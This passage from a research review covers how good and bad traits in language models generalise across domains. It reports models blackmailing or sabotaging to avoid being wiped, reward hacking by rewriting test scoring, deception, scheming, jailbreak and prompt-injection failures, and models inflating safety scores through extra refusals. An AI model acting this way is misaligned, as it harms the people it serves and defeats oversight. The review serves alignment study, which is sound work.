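The trait that spread was mostly careless advice, with much less outright malice. In a sample of 547,156 answers about medicine and home repairs, 25.4% were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria, but only 4.3% were unsafe by the stricter criteria from the original work on emergent misalignment. The slopes were similar under both sets of criteria.

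### How much a model learns and where it learns it

Mukherjee and colleagues tested two common ways to restrain training, which a developer might use to try to keep the damage from bad advice in the training data within one domain. Weight decay pulls parameters towards zero, and low-rank adaptation limits each weight update to a few directions. Across a range of settings on Qwen2.5-14B, neither changed the slope for any given pair of domains by more than 0.13.

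Lower learning rates reduced unsafe advice in other domains, but mainly because the models also learned less of it in the training domain. The slope of the line relating the two rates did not change. The persona account is a plausible explanation. If unsafe advice in every domain comes from one shared trait, a weaker update changes that trait less and the rates fall together. None of these settings makes a change confined to medicine easier to learn than a general one.

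Training only part of the network had a larger effect. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and these models have 28 to 64. The researchers updated three neighbouring layers at a time and froze the rest. The slope from medicine to home repairs was 0.63 when they trained the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained the last three. Training the last three layers gave the lower slope in all ten pairs of domains for unsafe advice, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within a single model.

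A lower slope doesn't always mean less transfer. In the table above, the line with the lower slope predicts more unsafe advice elsewhere when the rate in the training domain is 16%. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of runs whose rates in the training domain were within two points of each other. Training the last layers led to less unsafe advice elsewhere in 63% of the 1,450 comparisons, with a median difference of only two points. Among runs that had learned the trait well, with rates of at least 50% in the training domain, it did so in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

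Nobody knows why depth matters. When the researchers steered an unmodified Qwen2.5-14B with an "unsafe" direction, the middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. This counts against one guess, that changes to early layers reach every domain because all later layers use the features computed there, while the last layers mainly turn finished features into words. It also suggests that how easily a trait can be triggered at a layer does not predict how far the trait will spread when training changes that layer.

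The depth pattern also appeared when a model learned a useful skill. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages, then tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages. Training early layers again generally gave steeper slopes. Limiting training to the last layers may keep a bad trait from spreading, but it may also make useful skills carry over less well.

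Sycophancy was an exception to this pattern. Models were about as sycophantic in new domains as in the training domain, whether the researchers trained early or late layers. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this is because sycophancy spreads easily across domains.

Shared wording in the sycophancy prompts may be a simpler explanation. In the published examples for both law and medicine, users give their name and then state a false belief starting with "I believe that". All the sycophancy prompts, for training and testing, also come from the same earlier project. A model could do well on them by learning to agree with whatever follows "I believe that", which works in every domain and may be easy to learn at any depth. The examples of unsafe advice have no shared opening.

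Mukherjee and colleagues trained only bad traits, so applying their results to good ones is an inference. If good traits also follow lines like these, a slope below 1 is a serious problem at the reliability that safety requires. Suppose a model handles 99.9% of harmful requests safely in the training domain, and the line to another domain has α = 0 and β = 0.6. The model would then handle 96.8% safely in the other domain, which raises its failure rate from one in 1,000 to about one in 31.

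### The search for a separate safety subspace

If particular directions control safe behaviour, developers might be able to protect them from later training. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on five Llama and Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. The tests mainly used the models' weights, whereas the persona experiments used activations.

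The researchers subtracted the weights of each pretrained model from those of its aligned version. They then used singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, to rank directions by how much alignment training had changed the weights along them. The top directions formed a candidate "safety subspace". They built a second candidate the same way from models they had fine-tuned only on safe responses.

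Next they trained the models further, on either maths problems or harmful responses, and kept only the part of each weight change that lay inside the candidate subspace. The subspace contained about the same share of both changes, whereas one specific to safety should have contained a larger share of the harmful change. Changes inside the subspace did more than equally large changes in random directions to make the maths models better at maths and the harmful models more harmful. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that these directions affect behaviour strongly in general and have no special connection to safety.

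A defence that filters out changes in these directions would therefore also damage the model's useful abilities. The researchers trained models on a mixture of maths and 20% harmful data, then removed the part of the change inside the subspace. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they removed random parts, but maths accuracy fell faster. When they compared the weight changes from maths, harmful and safety training, the harmful and safety changes were never the most similar pair and were sometimes the least similar. In a final experiment, the activations for harmful and harmless prompts occupied overlapping regions.

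These findings are compatible with the steering experiments. A direction can control a trait and also have other functions, so adding it can make a model malicious even though removing it would damage useful abilities. The overlap between prompts does not strongly contradict those experiments, because a model has to represent a harmful request whether it refuses or complies, while the persona directions separate ways of responding. But the findings are evidence against the idea that safety training builds a self-contained module that every task can use, at least in models of this size and for structures that linear methods can detect.

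### Why training in good conduct may stay narrow

In the Anthropic post *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey had co-written the persona selection paper in February. A post about research plans is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment, but this one draws on work with far more capable models than those Mukherjee's and Ponkshe's groups studied.

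Gaps of this kind may also be getting harder to notice. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor only the model's text may therefore miss more of what leads to a bad action, which is partly why the team is working more on monitoring activations directly.

A little insecure code can change a model's character even though deliberate character training often doesn't, and the invented example with three characters suggests one possible reason. A careful assistant would almost never insert a security flaw, so a single flawed answer is strong evidence against that character. A sound answer is weak evidence for it, because careless and malicious characters often give sound answers too. In the example, one sound answer raises the probability of the careful character only from 90% to 91%.

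Many sound answers would eventually rule out the careless and malicious characters, but chat data alone could not rule out a fourth character who is careful in chat and reckless with tools.

The persona account also implies that two responses with the same immediate result can teach a model different characters. Marks and colleagues give the example of an assistant that must keep its system prompt confidential. It could say that it doesn't know what the prompt contains, or that it can't disclose the contents. Both answers keep the prompt confidential, but the first is a lie, and Marks and colleagues predict that training on that answer would make the assistant more willing to lie elsewhere.

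## Training good conduct in one field and testing it in others

If training works by changing which character a model plays, the most useful examples should be ones where a careless assistant would probably go wrong. In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported an experiment in which they rewarded good conduct in such conversations, then tested whether it appeared in fields the conversations had not covered.

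### Fifteen traits in twelve domains

The researchers started with fifteen traits, including familiar ones such as truthfulness, fairness and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). Two of the more specific traits were "downside-aware planning" and "constraint-honest pragmatism". The first means noticing serious hazards early and acting in steps that can be undone. The second means pursuing a goal without quietly breaking the rules that make the task legitimate. The bank's model would need this second trait when a transfer lacks an approval. The twelve domains included health, law, engineering, mathematics and creative writing.

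The researchers produced each conversation by giving a language model a description of one trait and one domain. They steered it towards realistic situations with conflicting interests, uncertain facts or pressure from the user, where neither general helpfulness nor a blanket refusal would be enough. Each conversation had its own scoring guide, which listed what a good response should do and which mistakes it should avoid.

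In one engineering example, a site director wants the status lights on the site's robots to look brighter before important visitors tour in 50 minutes. Changing the brightness requires a firmware update, and most of the 620 robots are in the middle of a job. The model's response advises against updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. It suggests a visual fix that leaves the firmware alone or, failing that, updating a few robots at their chargers and stopping if any fails to restart. The scoring guide gives credit for the least risky plan that works, concrete conditions for stopping and reversing the update, and a plain statement of the remaining risk. A bare refusal would meet almost none of these criteria.

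These conversations replaced 5% of one model's standard reinforcement-learning data, and the compute-matched baseline trained on the standard data alone.

New conversations from the same generator tested seven of the traits. The baseline averaged 0.406 on them, and the trait-trained model averaged 0.607. Training had covered all seven traits, so this shows only that the model learned its source task. Some traits remained weak, such as corrigibility, which rose only from 0.264 to 0.468.

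### Results on 53 outside evaluations

The 53 outside evaluations covered deception, harmful advice, health and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored instead of doing the task). The trait-trained model did better than the baseline on 44 of them, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. With so many comparisons, a few will look significant by chance, so the researchers applied a standard correction, after which 30 gains and 3 losses were still significant.

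In one example, a user wants a classifier to score higher on a set of tests and lets the model change any of the code. The baseline model proposed rewriting the evaluation function to return a fixed score, so the test would pass without any training. The trait-trained model proposed training a better classifier.

The gains also extended to tool use, although the added data did not explicitly train good conduct with tools. In a test of deceptive tool use, the rate of misbehaviour fell from 91.3% to 67.8%. This test changed the task as well as the subject, as in the bank example where refusals failed, so any improvement is encouraging, but a model that still misbehaves in two-thirds of such cases is far from safe to deploy.

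Sixteen of the evaluations used prompts drawn from real use of OpenAI's products. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across the 16 was only 3.6 points, which implies an average gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37 evaluations. Real prompts may leave less room for improvement, or the model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. Either way, 3.6 points is probably the better guide to how much ordinary users would benefit.

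### Excluding health, then training on health alone

The trait-trained model improved on 9 of 10 evaluations of physical and mental health, 7 of them significantly. Its training included health conversations, which could have caused these gains, so Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model with every health and science conversation removed from the 5%. That model showed similar gains on the health evaluations, including on tests that use scoring guides written by doctors.

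That model did have some health data in its training. Jagadeesh and colleagues mention that OpenAI includes such data at several stages. But the baseline had this background too, so it can't explain the difference between the two models. The model plausibly had the medical knowledge already, and learned from other subjects to use it more carefully.

The reverse experiment is a harder test because it measures whether training in one domain can improve conduct in many. The researchers filled the 5% with only health conversations that rewarded good conduct, then ran 19 evaluations on other subjects. The health-only model beat the baseline on 17 of them, 14 significantly, and did significantly worse on one. The average gain was 11.3 points. Four of the results appear below, and higher scores mean better behaviour.

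| Evaluation | Baseline | Health-only training | Significant gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 | Yes |
| Avoiding deception in the model's written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 | Yes |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 | Yes |
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 | No |

The general misalignment test comes from the original research on emergent misalignment, so it is the most direct check on whether good conduct spreads the way bad conduct did. Scores rose by 3.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.27). But the baseline was already 0.840, which left limited room for improvement.

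The reward-hacking result is the most striking, since training on conversations about medicine apparently made a model cheat less at programming. However, the size of the effect is uncertain. In a separate analysis of impossible coding tasks by Jagadeesh and colleagues, the twelve-domain model and the baseline misbehaved at nearly the same rate (49.7% and 47.3%). Their main evaluation of such tasks found a large difference, and they don't explain the discrepancy.

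How far these tests are from the training is also debatable. A model that admits it can't verify a medical study and one that admits it can't make a program work are doing different tasks in different domains, but both are showing the same trait, honesty about a failure. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge this overlap and regard it as part of their hypothesis that a fairly small number of traits govern behaviour in many situations. Their results support the idea that honesty learned in one field appears in another, but provide much less evidence about whether training in honesty would also make a model fairer or more willing to be shut down. To find out, the researchers would have to leave a trait out of the training and test it afterwards, but their experiments left out only domains.

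### Checking the reward, refusals and ability

The gains seem to have required the scoring guides, not just difficult and varied conversations. The researchers trained another model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction-following instead of the traits. On ten representative outside evaluations, this model did not improve significantly over the baseline, while the trait-trained model improved significantly on seven.

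A model can also do well on safety tests by refusing more often. On the alignment evaluations, the trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. In everyday conversations, the rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Some of the extra refusals may be appropriate, because many evaluations include requests a model should decline.

Jagadeesh and colleagues therefore compared the models on prompts that neither had refused. The trait-trained model scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of the 20 were the trait tests from the same generator as the training data, and the average gain on the other 13 was about 0.06. On some of those 13, the two models scored almost the same. The score for avoiding scheming (secretly working against the people in charge) was 0.549 for the baseline and 0.551 for the trait-trained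 model, and the score for avoiding deception in written reasoning fell from 0.613 to 0.610.

These figures may understate the benefit, because they leave out every prompt where the trait-trained model behaved better by refusing. They still suggest that the improvement in scheming depended more on refusals than the improvement in reward hacking did. In reward hacking, the gain was 0.218 and both models seldom refused. That result is therefore more relevant to a developer who needs a model to keep working while behaving well.

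The training did not seem to reduce the model's abilities. Scores rose by 4.7 points on graduate-level science questions and by 7.1 on a software engineering benchmark, and both gains were significant. These gains make the results slightly harder to interpret, because evaluations of health advice or factual accuracy partly measure ability. A more able model would score better on them even if its character had not changed.

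### How closely alignment scores move together

The case for training on traits depends partly on the idea that different kinds of good conduct have a common cause. If they do, models that do well on one alignment evaluation should tend to do well on others. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this with 13 OpenAI models and 33 evaluations. For every pair of evaluations, they calculated a rank correlation, which is 1 if the models rank in the same order on both, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

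The average correlation was 0.107. When the researchers shuffled the scores at random, 95% of the averages fell between −0.019 and 0.029, so the real figure is unlikely to be due to chance. But the correlation is very weak, and a model that beats another on one evaluation has roughly a 54% chance of beating it on a second.

They also used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores, or component, that accounts for the most variation between models. This component accounted for 28.2%. With 13 models there can be at most 12 components, so an average one would account for about 8%. In the shuffled data, the largest component accounted for 15% to 21%. The evaluations therefore have more in common than chance would produce, but the largest component leaves more than 70% of the variation unexplained.

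Some of the overlap reflects general ability. After the researchers adjusted for scores in science, mathematics and programming, the average correlation fell to 0.063, although the largest component still accounted for 28.8%. Two evaluations of reward hacking did not correlate strongly with each other, which casts doubt on the view that each measures a general tendency to cheat. The models also came from one company, so changes in its training methods may make their scores rise and fall together.

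The training experiments found much more transfer than the correlations would suggest. From the correlations alone, a developer might reasonably expect training on health to do little for programming. The experiments are better evidence because the researchers changed the training and measured the effect.

### Resistance to later harmful training

People with other aims may train a deployed model further. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models to give inaccurate or unsafe medical advice and measured how far the models' scores fell.

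| Evaluation | Fall in model without reinforcement learning | Fall in trait-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (realistic medical conversations) | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse medical advice, but the damage spread much less to other subjects in the trait-trained model. Its scores fell by an average of 0.26 less than the other model's on the three non-health evaluations, compared with 0.07 less on the two health evaluations.

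The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so it was not the compute-matched baseline from the other experiments. The researchers point out that a large amount of ordinary reinforcement learning might make a model's behaviour just as hard to change, so they call this evidence preliminary.

Their experiment with harmful prompts has a proper baseline. They told both the baseline model and the trait-trained model to act as a source of bad medical guidance, then tested them on five health and mental health evaluations. The baseline's average score fell from 0.395 to 0.144, while the trait-trained model's fell from 0.455 to about 0.336. When told to give careful medical guidance instead, both models improved by about the same amount, so the training had not made the model generally less responsive to instructions. However, all five evaluations concerned health, which was one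 of the training domains, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model would resist harmful prompts as well in a domain it had not trained on.

### Would more domains have helped?

A developer with a fixed budget for safety data has to decide how many domains to spread it over. OpenAI's experiments don't show whether covering more domains is better, because OpenAI tested the twelve-domain and health-only models on different sets of evaluations. Their average gains of 9.1 and 11.3 points are therefore not comparable.

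The health-only and twelve-domain models can be roughly compared on how well they avoided reward hacking. The health-only model gained 26 points over the baseline. The twelve-domain model gained 22 points, counting only prompts that neither it nor the baseline refused. Each refused fewer than 4% of the prompts, so excluding refusals should make little difference. Training on one domain therefore did about as well as training on twelve on this evaluation. But the health conversations resembled the data that OpenAI normally uses for health training, so the two datasets may have differed in more than their range of subjects. Health may also be an unusually good source of training data, since medical questions often require a model to weigh evidence, admit doubt and consider the user's safety.

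A clearer experiment would keep the trait data at 5% and draw it from one, three, six or twelve domains. It would try several different sets of domains at each number and give every model the same tests. The results would show whether failures on new domains decrease as the theory of random domains predicts, or whether one well-chosen domain is enough.

*Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared safety examples chosen for variety across categories of harm with the same number chosen at random, though on the narrower problem of keeping a model safe during other fine-tuning. With 150 examples, the harmfulness score was 1.32 for the varied set and 1.48 for the random set, compared with 2.37 without any safety examples. With 1,000 examples, the scores were 0.53 and 0.57. Choosing for variety helped, but the number of examples mattered more, and a large random sample probably covers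 most categories anyway.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, ran a similar test with harmful data on one 14-billion-parameter model. Spreading a fixed amount of harmful data over four domains produced misaligned answers 26.9% of the time, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains. The difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Training on two domains, code and finance, gave 41.0%, so the choice of domains may matter more than their number.

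Nadaf also used a more sensitive measure, the probability that the model assigned to prepared misaligned answers. Training on four domains together raised this probability more than merging the weight changes from four separate training runs did, and the extra effect was about a tenth of the total. But when Nadaf also accounted for the probability of good answers, merging had the larger effect.

A count of domains also ignores how far apart they are. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) compares a model's activations for each test prompt with its average activations for the harmful training prompts, both taken before that training. It reports that the further a prompt was from this average, the less the model misbehaved on it after training, in all twelve settings tested. OpenAI's split between health and everything else doesn't measure this distance. If good conduct also weakens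 with distance, gains on the most distant prompts, which a developer is least likely to have tested, may be much smaller than the average gain over 19 evaluations.

### Automated researchers and transfer within one failure

In August 2026, Anthropic published a different kind of transfer experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The agents worked on one failure at a time. They read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes, and planned the next attempt based on the resulting scores.

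For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. The researchers held back another benchmark for the same failure to test transfer, and did not tell the agents about it. For deception, the agents worked on tests of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, and the held-out benchmark gave the model other incentives to deceive. For power seeking, the held-out benchmark was only a new set of games from the same collection. The transfer test for prompt injection, in which a document or tool output contains hidden instructions, was more demanding because it moved from text prompts to an agent using tools.

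For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method improved on the untrained model's held-out result. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. In automated conversations designed to provoke misconduct, these methods reduced the average severity of prompt-injection failures from 8.7 to 2.1 on a ten-point scale, and the average severity of deception from 7.5 to about 5.7.

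Chen and colleagues tested transfer between more similar tasks than OpenAI did. A method that reduced deception on one benchmark had to reduce it on another, whereas OpenAI's health-only model had to behave better in other fields and on other kinds of failure. Chen and colleagues did not check whether fixing one failure in these small models improved or worsened the other nine. Their results are therefore useful to a developer who knows which failure to fix, but less relevant to failures that nobody has anticipated.

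In separate experiments on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents tried to reduce ten failures at once. All ten improved in both models, but this did not test transfer between failures because every one was a target. Refusing more requests was again an easy way to gain points. Of the 73 versions of the smaller model that the researchers' checks rejected, 69 had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests.

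Anthropic also reports that Claude Sonnet 5 took about 60 hours to find a fix for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The fix used just over 2,000 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet had been trying to improve the score on that same audit, so the result does not show how well the fix would work elsewhere. Anthropic did not test whether the agents' fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. OpenAI mixed its trait data into the standard data, so the trait data had to work alongside such training from the start.

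The agents' experiments had no compute-matched baseline, but an additional experiment makes it less likely that ordinary training caused the improvement. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents work on a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). Three other teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods produced almost no average change on the jailbreak tests the teams had not used. The successful methods had to improve several benchmarks at once, with different sources and styles of attack, and this variety seems to have made them carry over.

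## Training on reasons and principles compared with training on examples of the test

A developer who finds a model misbehaving in a test can train it on examples that resemble the test, or leave the test out of the data and teach the model why the behaviour is wrong. Anthropic tried both after its Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios. Teaching reasons took far less data, and the resulting model also did better on a broader audit.

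### The honeypots and the suspected cause

Kutasov and colleagues measured misbehaviour with three honeypot evaluations, in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. In the blackmail scenario, the model handles a company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. It reads that an employee is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned that it was an ethical grey area, but that being wiped would end their work towards the goal.

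Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models finished pretraining before Anthropic published the scenarios, so their pretraining data could not have included discussion of them.

Kutasov and colleagues considered two other causes of the misbehaviour before blaming the gap in safety training. The alignment rewards might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, or training in other skills might have had a bad side effect. They discount both, partly because misbehaviour fell during a later run of reinforcement learning. But that run used only environments that target harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about the effects of training in other skills.

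A test that varied the AI's name supports their view more directly. In the research sabotage scenario, Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that the model treats the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and, where safety training gives it no guidance, relies on what it learned in pretraining about AIs in such stories, many of which are science fiction. Sonnet 4 still misbehaved fairly often when the AI was called Claude, so the Claude character offered only partial protection.

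### Training on near-copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios built like the honeypots, each with a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did not take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The average misbehaviour rate on the three honeypots fell only from 22% to 15%, even though every training example showed the right action in a very similar situation.

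Next the researchers changed how the assistant explained itself by adding instructions to the system prompt when generating responses. They removed the instructions before training. The best set told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and oppose deception. It also told the model to object openly to unjust rules but leave the final decision to humans. Fine-tuning on responses generated with this set cut the rate to about 3%. The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset and got similar results, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

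The assistant declined the unethical option in both sets of transcripts. In one transcript from the better set, it said that altering performance data would falsify records, called the performance measure inadequate and looked for a proper way to contest it. Responses generated without the extra instructions tended to ignore the unethical option and do the assigned work.

The persona account predicts this difference. A character that silently passes up a chance to cheat may be honest, but it may also have missed the chance or judged it too risky. Few characters that would misbehave elsewhere would explain that falsifying records is wrong.

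### Advice to people with dilemmas of their own

Increasing the better transcripts from about 30 million to about 85 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) lowered the rate to about 1%. The researchers then matched that result with 3 million tokens of very different data, conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and asks for advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant gives a thoughtful answer.

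| Fine-tuning data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, right action | about 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, right action with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data contained only chat, while the honeypots require a model to act through tools. The result is surprising because refusals learned in chat often fail when a model acts through tools. After this training, the model in the blackmail scenario compared five options, including blackmail and telling management about the affair. It concluded that the company had decided to wipe it through a legitimate process and that it should comply.

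Making the advice data took six steps:

1. The researchers divided Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why, into short sections.
2. For these sections, they generated situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem, such as arbitrating a copyright dispute over AI-generated content.
3. Claude drafted the user's message.
4. Claude reviewed the draft and improved it.
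5. Claude wrote a first response, with added instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Claude reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the response to fit it as closely as possible.

Without step 4, the misbehaviour rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method's rate. Without step 6, it was 19%, barely below the untrained model's 22%. Conversations about ethical dilemmas therefore did little on their own, and nearly all the benefit depended on the quality of the answers.

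Step 5 included the kind of instruction that had worked well on the near-copies, but here it had almost no effect until Claude also rewrote the answers. Perhaps a mediocre example can still help when it closely resembles the test because the model can copy the action, while the model can learn only principles from an example in a different setting.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. Their ablation doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons, because rewriting an answer can also change its recommendation, tone and thoroughness. A cleaner experiment would keep each final recommendation, delete the explanation and train on what remained. The experiment with near-copies comes closer, since the assistant declined the unethical option in every transcript, but the added instructions could have changed more than the explanations.

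The advice-trained model also did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, ahead of both models trained on near-copies with ethical reasoning. Anthropic's released models follow the same pattern. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the honeypots, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The two models differ in many other ways, so the controlled comparison is stronger evidence.

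### Documents about the constitution, and stories

If a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, developers could try to change what it learned there. Kutasov and colleagues trained a pretrained model further on documents that Claude had written about the constitution, in the style of ordinary pretraining text. They then fine-tuned it on a small, general set of conversations so that it could chat. They also generated fictional stories in which AIs behave well.

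Training on a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The starting rate is higher than the 22% above because this experiment began with a pretrained model and measured blackmail alone. None of the stories was about blackmail or aimed at the other honeypots, and many described ordinary difficult conversations with users. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

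A story can describe a character's thoughts as well as its actions. The researchers used this to portray AIs that set healthy boundaries, handle self-criticism and stay calm under pressure, on the theory that a model's representation of a character comes largely from human psychology. They concede that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might have worked equally well, and they did not compare the two kinds of story.

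Kutasov and colleagues tested whether the document format mattered by turning each document into a conversation in which a user asks about the assistant's values and the assistant replies with the same information. Models trained on the documents recalled the constitution better and made up less about it than models trained on the conversations. The difference was smaller on open-ended questions. The researchers think models are used to learning facts from documents, while a conversation full of unfamiliar claims may partly teach the assistant to invent things.

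Remembering a constitution is different from acting on it, though the experimental models that recalled more facts also gave better answers to open-ended questions and did better on the blackmail test. The models still answered differently when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked "what do you think", and this gap remained even in Opus 4.5. The training had apparently taught the models a good deal about Claude without getting them to fully identify as Claude.

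The improvement also lasted through later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a Haiku-sized model, one with only general fine-tuning and three that had first trained on the constitution documents. After all four went through reinforcement learning for harmlessness, the three trained on the documents kept their lead. However, the researchers do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement-learning environments reward cheating.

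### Tools that the model never needed

Kutasov and colleagues also tested a much easier way to add variety. Their standard harmlessness environments covered many topics, but most consisted of a harmful request with a short system prompt or none. They left the user's message unchanged and added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts, some of which described circumstances in which helping with the harmful request might seem acceptable. The tools were never useful for the request, and a human was always present in the conversation.

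Scores on the honeypots improved noticeably faster when the training mix included these altered environments, an effect Kutasov and colleagues call small but significant. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so either could be responsible.

Adding unused tools to chat data is an easy way to get the variety in inputs required by the theory for linear models. But the right response was still a written reply, so the model got no practice in refraining from harmful tool calls. This may be why the effect was small.

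### One dataset, two sets of values

Examples of good behaviour, such as refusals in chat, often fit several rules. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested whether documents can determine which rule a model learns. The method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on generated documents that discuss its model spec (a developer's statement of how the model should behave). Kutasov advised the project, so it is not an independent replication, but it used open-weight models from other companies.

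In their first experiment, Li and colleagues wrote two specs with the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but different reasons for them. In one spec the reason was a liking for affordable things, and in the other it was a liking for American things. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B on documents about each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations about cheese.

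The copies learned different values. The first preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not fine-tuned on cheese showed these values more weakly. The cheese examples therefore made the values stronger, even though they contained no information about which value was the right one. They seem to have strengthened whichever explanation the model had already learned.

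### From cheese to blackmail

Li and colleagues then applied the method to misbehaviour by agents. In their tests, a model runs a company's email, learns that it may be replaced, and can prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data consisted of single chat exchanges. The spec explained how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced.

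| Model | Before | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

The table shows how often each model misbehaved. The middle column shows a strong baseline, based on an OpenAI method that trains a model on its reasoning about the spec as well as on its answers. Models trained on both the documents and the fine-tuning misbehaved far less often than models trained on either alone. On both models, documents followed by fine-tuning on answers alone also beat the baseline. Leaving the reasoning out of training is an advantage for monitoring, because training a model's written reasoning directly may make it a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

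These tests differed from the fine-tuning data in format, since they involved long documents and tools, but their subject was much closer to the training. The spec dealt with self-preservation and protecting one's goals, which are the motives the tests involve. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a principle it has read about to a new kind of task. It is weaker evidence about principles that no document covers. The cheese experiment, whose tests extended to art and transport, may be better evidence about those.

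Models trained on the documents also needed fewer fine-tuning examples. Li and colleagues varied the number of examples from 1,250 to 80,000. Without the documents, Qwen2.5-32B needed about 40 times as many examples to get the same results. Qwen3-32B needed about 60 times as many if the examples contained only answers, and 10 times as many if they also contained reasoning.

These ratios don't count the 41 million tokens of documents, and each point in the comparison comes from one training run. With enough examples that included reasoning, the version of Qwen3-32B trained without the documents also caught up, and both versions almost stopped misbehaving. Either the documents add nothing with that many examples, or the test had become too easy to show a difference. Li and colleagues say harder tests are needed to find out.

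### Explaining rules or adding more of them

A developer writing a spec has to choose between explaining its rules and making them more detailed. OpenAI's Model Spec leans towards explicit rules and Claude's constitution towards explained values, and until recently the arguments for either approach were mostly philosophical. Li and colleagues compared three specs with the same five core rules. The first had only the rules, the second added the reasons for each rule, and the third instead added many subrules to match the second in length. They trained one model for each spec, all on the same amount of data.

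Both additions reduced misbehaviour. The models' reasoning showed a clearer difference in how often they twisted their own safety rules to justify harm:

| Model | Rules only | With subrules | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 20% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% | 2% | 0% |

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, trained models not to take covert actions. According to The Decoder, some of these models showed the same habit, misquoting the rules to excuse bad behaviour. If a rule comes without a reason, a model can make up a convenient one, so it makes sense that explanations helped more than subrules. But subrules helped too, so the experiment offers little support for the view that detailed rules are useless.

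### Widening the decisions as well as the settings

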